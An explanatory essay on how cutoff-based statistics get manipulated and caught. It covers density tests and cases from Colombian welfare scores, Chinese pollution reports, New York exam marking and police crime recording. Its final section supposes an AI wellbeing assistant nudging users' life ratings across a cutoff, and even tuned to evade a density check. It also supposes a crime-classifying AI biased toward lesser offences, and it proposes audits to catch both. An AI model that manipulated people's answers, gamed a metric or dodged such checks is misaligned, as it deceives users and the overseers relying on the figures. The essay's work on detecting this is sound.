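Here is an invented exam with a pass mark of 65, in which graders have lifted some of the pupils who narrowly failed:

| Score | 57–58 | 59–60 | 61–62 | 63–64 | 65–66 | 67–68 | 69–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils a smooth curve predicts | 170 | 180 | 190 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 230 |
| Pupils recorded | 170 | 180 | 190 | 110 | 300 | 220 | 230 |

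Pupils' knowledge doesn't change abruptly between 64 and 65, so the number of pupils at each score should change gradually. An analyst can fit a curve to the scores well away from the pass mark and use it to predict the numbers next to it. Here there are 90 fewer pupils than predicted just below the pass mark and 90 more than predicted just above it. Graders apparently raised the scores of 45% of the 200 pupils who should have scored 63 or 64.

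The economist Justin McCrary turned this idea into a formal test. In the version that McCrary (2007) set out in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, the analyst first draws a histogram with narrow bars, none of which straddles the cutoff. The analyst then smooths the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to the nearest ones, and compares the heights at which the two curves reach the cutoff:

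θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If the distribution is smooth, θ is close to zero. In the invented exam, θ is ln 300 − ln 110, or about 1.0, using only the two columns beside the pass mark, so pupils are 2.7 times as common just above the mark as just below it. The last step is to check whether the jump is larger than chance would produce in a sample of that size.

McCrary tried the test on the US House of Representatives and found no detectable jump at 50% in elections to the House, where neither party can fix its share of the vote exactly. The test did show strong evidence of manipulation in votes on bills, where members can make deals beforehand and see whether the others keep them.

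### Colombia, China and New York

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring poor families from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their answers about housing, schooling and income. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipal governments ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. Scores did not clearly bunch at or just below 47 until local officials received the scoring formula, some time after July 1997. The bunching appeared in 1998 and grew over the next five years.

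Colombia's 1999 recession would not explain a sharp edge at exactly 47, though it could have pushed more families below that score. Household surveys with no benefits attached also showed no jump there in 1993, 1997 or 2003. Camacho and Conover found that one municipality had recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. In most places the score matched the recorded answers, so someone had probably falsified the answers and let the computer work out the score. Camacho and Conover's rough estimate is that 3 million people had their scores changed.

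Chinese cities had a similar cutoff for air pollution. A "blue-sky day" was one on which the official pollution index did not exceed 100, and the central government considered the number of these days when it evaluated city officials. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) examined confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010, mainly of PM10, the small airborne particles behind most of the bad days. In 61 cities, days just on the clean side of the cutoff were suspiciously more common than days just past it, while chance alone would have flagged about six cities.

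Officials could also reach the target honestly, for example by closing factories towards the end of the year. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would bring more days below the cutoff without causing a sudden jump there, because nobody can control the air precisely enough to keep pollution just under the cutoff every time. They also tested each pollutant's concentration instead of the published index, because the index formula can create jumps even in data nobody has manipulated.

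A jump doesn't directly show how many days were misreported. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang later estimated, in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (2020), that manipulation accounted for between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

The best evidence on prevention comes from New York, where researchers could see what happened after the state changed its rules. To graduate from high school, pupils had to pass state exams called the Regents, which teachers at their own school marked. The passing score was usually 65, or 55 for a lower diploma. According to Andrews (2016), pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would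 have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all tests taken.

The rules had made this easier. Teachers had to mark maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. Even if everyone is honest, this rule raises the pass rate, because teachers correct some marks that were too low but never reconsider a 66 that should have been a 63.

In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central locations, and manipulation disappeared.

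Dee and colleagues found that inflating a failing score to a pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some pupils moved on without learning the basics well.

### Changes that leave no jump

Teachers in New York created a jump in the distribution of scores because they moved some pupils across the pass mark and didn't change the other scores. If they had added 3 points to every score, the whole curve would have shifted to the right and stayed smooth. Ghanem and Zhang make the same point about a city that subtracts a fixed amount from every pollution reading. The number of blue-sky days would rise, but the density test would not detect the change.

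The test can also miss manipulation if people move cases both ways across the cutoff. McCrary imagines a school where pupils who fail an exam must attend summer school, and teachers decide which pupils would benefit from it. The teachers fail some pupils who had just passed and pass an equal number who had just failed. Many scores are then false, but the number of pupils on each side of the cutoff hasn't changed.

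Wellbeing surveys raise another difficulty because Gallup's ladder allows only 11 answers. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that the usual tests can perform poorly when scores come in separate steps, and proposes an alternative. With so few steps, it is hard to say what a smooth distribution would look like. If 200 people answer 6 and 250 answer 7, some may have moved up, or people may prefer the number 7.

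Most crime labels have no underlying score, so an auditor can't look for bunching between burglary and unlawful entry. The test might work where the offence depends on a number, such as the $1,000 threshold for grand larceny in New York. But shops often charge $999, so the auditor would first have to know how many stolen goods really cost just under $1,000.

A jump can also have an innocent cause. If pupils who fail may try again, passing scores pile up above the cutoff even if nobody cheats, so Dee and colleagues counted only each pupil's first attempt. Therapists who discharge patients as soon as they drop below the cutoff would create a similar pile-up, even if every questionnaire were accurate.

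### A second source on the same condition

An independent measure can reveal a shift that leaves no jump in the data. For example, China automated its pollution monitors, mostly in 2012 and 2013. The equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, but stations began sending their readings to the central government in real time, which made it much harder for city officials to leave out bad hours or report lower numbers.

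*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) covers 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped as soon as a city switched to automated monitoring, by 35% of the average reading after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, so the air had not suddenly got dirtier. The old reports had left out about a third of the pollution on average. A density test on those reports could have detected only the underreporting right at the blue-sky cutoff.

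Some cities underreported air pollution even after monitoring was automated. RT Magazine's *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China* describes a study that found this in four of five cities between 2015 and 2017, particularly on very polluted days.

For crime, the usual second source is a victim survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of the public what crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police. Suppose a survey implies that victims reported 50,000 burglaries in each of two years, but the police recorded 45,000 in the first year and 40,000 in the second. Then the fall in recorded burglary probably comes from worse recording. The police can't alter what victims tell an interviewer. But a survey of households misses burgled shops, has sampling error and can't show which files are wrong. Hospital records are a useful check on shootings and stabbings,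 but less so on crimes that seldom put anyone in hospital.

A health service could check recorded recoveries by counting how many "recovered" patients return for treatment. If a clinic's recovery rate rises from 48% to 52% while the share of its recovered patients who return within a year rises from 10% to 20%, some of the recoveries were probably brief or never happened. But people can relapse after a real recovery, so it would be fairer to compare one clinic's return rate before and after it gets a new target than to treat every returning patient as a false recovery. The check can also miss false recoveries, because some people who are still ill give up on the service or pay for a private therapist, and a long waiting list might put others off returning.

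Comparing diagnoses with treatment, as the insurers did with anaemia and blood transfusions, follows the same logic and has the same weakness. The comparison works only if the second measure responds to the condition in roughly the same way throughout.

### What audits find

An audit takes longer than a statistical test, but it can show which cases were recorded wrongly. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, carried out its most extensive inspection of crime recording, examining over 8,000 reports of crime made to the police in the year to October 2013. *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* states that the police had failed to record 19% of crimes, or more than 800,000 a year.

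Police failed to record 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, according to The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog*. Inspectors also found that police had wrongly cancelled their records of more than 200 rapes and more than 250 violent crimes.

Auditors who look only at finished crime files will never find a crime that went unrecorded, so they have to start with what the public told the police.

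An officer who forgets to record an assault leaves the same gap as one who wants a lower figure, so the gap doesn't show why the record is missing. In HMIC's survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those who decided whether to record crimes reported performance and other pressures. But the inquiry rejected claims that officers were under pressure to manipulate the figures, according to Public Sector Executive.

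A national audit may also be too small to judge each force. If HMIC had divided 8,000 reports evenly among the 43 forces in England and Wales, each would have had about 190. An estimate of 19% for one force could easily be off by 5 or 6 points.

Better recording makes the crime figures look worse. If police record 81 of every 100 crimes one year and all 100 the next, recorded crime rises by 23% even though the number of crimes hasn't changed. A chief who improves recording could easily be blamed for a rise in crime, unless the force publishes the audit results beside the crime count.

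Washington's police department used to have a permanent check of this kind, a Staff Review Unit that did not answer to patrol commanders. The unit compared the offence on each report with the facts written underneath it and could send the report back. The department disbanded the unit around 2013 and never replaced it, according to *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026).

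The inspector general's July 2026 report describes other missing controls. An authorised user could change the offence on an approved report without anyone else signing off, and the system didn't notify the officer who wrote the report. The software kept a log of who edited what, but no unit had the job of reviewing it regularly. The division responsible for identifying risks had never examined the accuracy of crime reports, even after outside investigations began. According to NOTUS, officers who were afraid to raise concerns had no way to complain anonymously.

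None of this proves intent, and Newsday noted that the report did not indicate any. But it helps explain how a captain could downgrade hundreds of thefts before anyone stopped him.

The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations. It restricted some editing permissions in April 2026 and is setting up a unit to audit reports, which it expects to be fully operational by the start of 2027. The unit will be independent of the police districts but will belong to the chief's office. This should protect it from pressure by district commanders to lower the figures, but less so from pressure by the chief.

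The department also rejected part of one recommendation by the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, which wanted the new unit to compare emergency calls with crime reports. The department replied that call operators aren't trained to classify offences, so their descriptions will naturally differ from the final label. This is true, but the inspector general was also looking for calls that never became reports. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record calls about three separate burglaries under one number, mistakenly believing that they concerned a single event. The police corrected the record after the dispatcher queried the instruction.

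### Changing the statistic or the people who produce it

Audits find wrong labels afterwards, but a government can also make such labels less rewarding or harder to produce. The cheapest way is to publish more than the headcount. The OECD recommends reporting both the average and the share of people below a threshold, and suggests that statistics offices could also publish the share who chose each answer from 0 to 10. Readers could then see whether a rise in the thriving share came only from people near the cutoff, but they could not tell whether higher answers meant better lives.

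Crime categories can't be averaged, but a police force could publish neighbouring categories together. If thefts fall by 500 and cases of "taking property without right" rise by 450, readers can see that most of the fall may be relabelling. Washington's list of nine offences leaves out the second category, so readers can't make this comparison from it.

The NHS already counts a patient as reliably recovered only if their score crosses the threshold and changes by a minimum amount, though this rewards staff who exaggerate how ill patients are at the start.

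The safeguard with the strongest evidence is to stop people from assigning the scores that they are judged on. New York and China both tried this, and the recorded figures changed at once. Outside scorers usually cost more, and they may have interests of their own, as insurers do when they audit hospitals. They also need the original evidence. New York's outside graders had the pupils' answers, but someone reviewing a crime report may have only what the officer chose to write.

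A survey can also randomise the order of its questions. This reveals how much an earlier question changes the answers, as Gallup's experiment with political questions showed, but it doesn't stop the change. The OECD instead recommends a consistent order, which makes results easier to compare from year to year. A statistics office should choose the order before the first survey, so that nobody can pick a more flattering one later.

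Colombia's government wrote a new questionnaire for its second census of the poor, which began in 2003, and tried to prevent manipulation by keeping the scoring formula secret. Officials can't easily aim for a score of 47 if they don't know which answers produce it. But families also can't easily challenge a score that nobody will explain. Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the second census as well.

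Governments could also keep publishing the headcount but stop tying targets, bonuses or promotions to it. This would remove an obvious motive for manipulating the figure, but also some of the pressure on bad services to improve. It might not prevent much manipulation, either. Dee and colleagues found evidence that school ratings and teachers' performance pay did not explain the inflated exam scores in New York. Teachers seem to have wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Someone may be tempted to help a person across any cutoff that decides something important for that person.

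### The case for keeping cutoffs

Governments should not publish only averages, because an average can rise while life gets worse for the worst-off people. Suppose 900 people's life ratings rise by 0.2 on average and the other 100, who were already miserable, each drop by a full point. The average for all 1,000 rises by 0.08. The share of people at 4 or below would draw attention to the group that needs help, provided some of them had been above 4 before.

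Cutoffs are also easier to explain, and many decisions need one. A clinic either offers a patient treatment or doesn't, and a family either gets subsidised insurance or pays for its own. A city council can plan more easily for 3,000 people who need help than for an average distress score of 6.2.

A statistics office could keep these advantages and make manipulation harder by publishing the share of people at or above each of several cutoffs chosen in advance. Moving people from 6 to 7 would raise the share at or above 7 but leave the shares at or above 5, 6 and 8 unchanged. A real improvement could be equally narrow, but if only the share with a target rose, year after year, that would deserve an investigation.

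### When an AI persuades or classifies

The New York and Chinese studies tested safeguards on teachers and officials. Applying them to AI is a proposal, and some would work better than others.

The maker of the wellbeing assistant earns more when more customers count as thriving. If the assistant concentrates on people who answer 6, there should be too few 6s and too many 7s among its users. A statistics office could look for this by comparing users with similar non-users, without having to guess what a smooth distribution looks like on an 11-point scale. But if the company expected this check, it could train the assistant to move people from 5 to 6 as well, which would fill the gap at 6.

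It would help if a separate body ran the survey, kept respondents' names secret and published only the totals. The company could not then train its assistant on individual answers or target people about to be interviewed. But the assistant could still talk to those people, and if it learned to raise ratings in its own app, they might also give higher answers in the national survey.

One way to detect such movement is to offer the assistant to a random half of the people who want it and make the others wait. The survey body would interview both groups and ask their friends how they seem to be doing. If users rate their lives higher than those still waiting, but their friends notice no difference, the office should be wary of counting the rise as progress. Friends can miss a real change, so this comparison is only one piece of evidence.

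When an AI assigns the labels, a log of label changes is less useful than it would have been in Washington, because if the AI chooses the lesser offence at the start, there is no change to log. The police would need to record which version of the AI classified each file, what instructions it had and what evidence it used.

But AI also allows a check that is nearly impossible with people. A police force can keep 1,000 doubtful files from old cases and have each new version of the software classify them before using it on new cases. Suppose the old version gives the lesser label to 600 files and the new version gives it to 620, and this difference is larger than repeated runs of the same version produce. The files are the same, so the software must have caused the difference.

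This doesn't show which version is right. Experienced coders have to check that by classifying a random sample of files without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose they disagree with the AI on 80 of 400 files. If the AI and the coders were equally inclined to choose the lesser offence, the AI would have chosen it in about 40 of the 80. If it chose it in 60, the AI is more inclined to do so than the coders are. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

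The sample has to include files with each label, because an auditor who checks only those labeled serious will find only mistakes that made crime look worse. The coders also need the witness statements or recordings, not just the AI's summary. They can't use the same AI to help them, because its bias would affect the check too.

Some classifiers also give a probability for each label. An auditor could then check whether these probabilities bunch around the point where the label changes, which is impossible when an officer simply chooses between two offences. This check might expose someone who had altered individual results, but it would not expose an AI that rated all doubtful files as slightly less serious, because the whole distribution would shift smoothly.

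The most direct safeguard is never to train the AI on the statistic. For example, the developer of a crime classifier would train it on expert-labelled files and would not reward it for a lower crime total. The same rule must also apply when choosing between versions, since keeping the one with the lowest crime total has much the same effect.

Outsiders would find this rule hard to enforce. A company could truthfully say it had never trained its assistant on the thriving share, even if it had rewarded the assistant for keeping customers who rated their lives highly. An inspector would need to see what the company rewarded during training and how the rejected versions scored.
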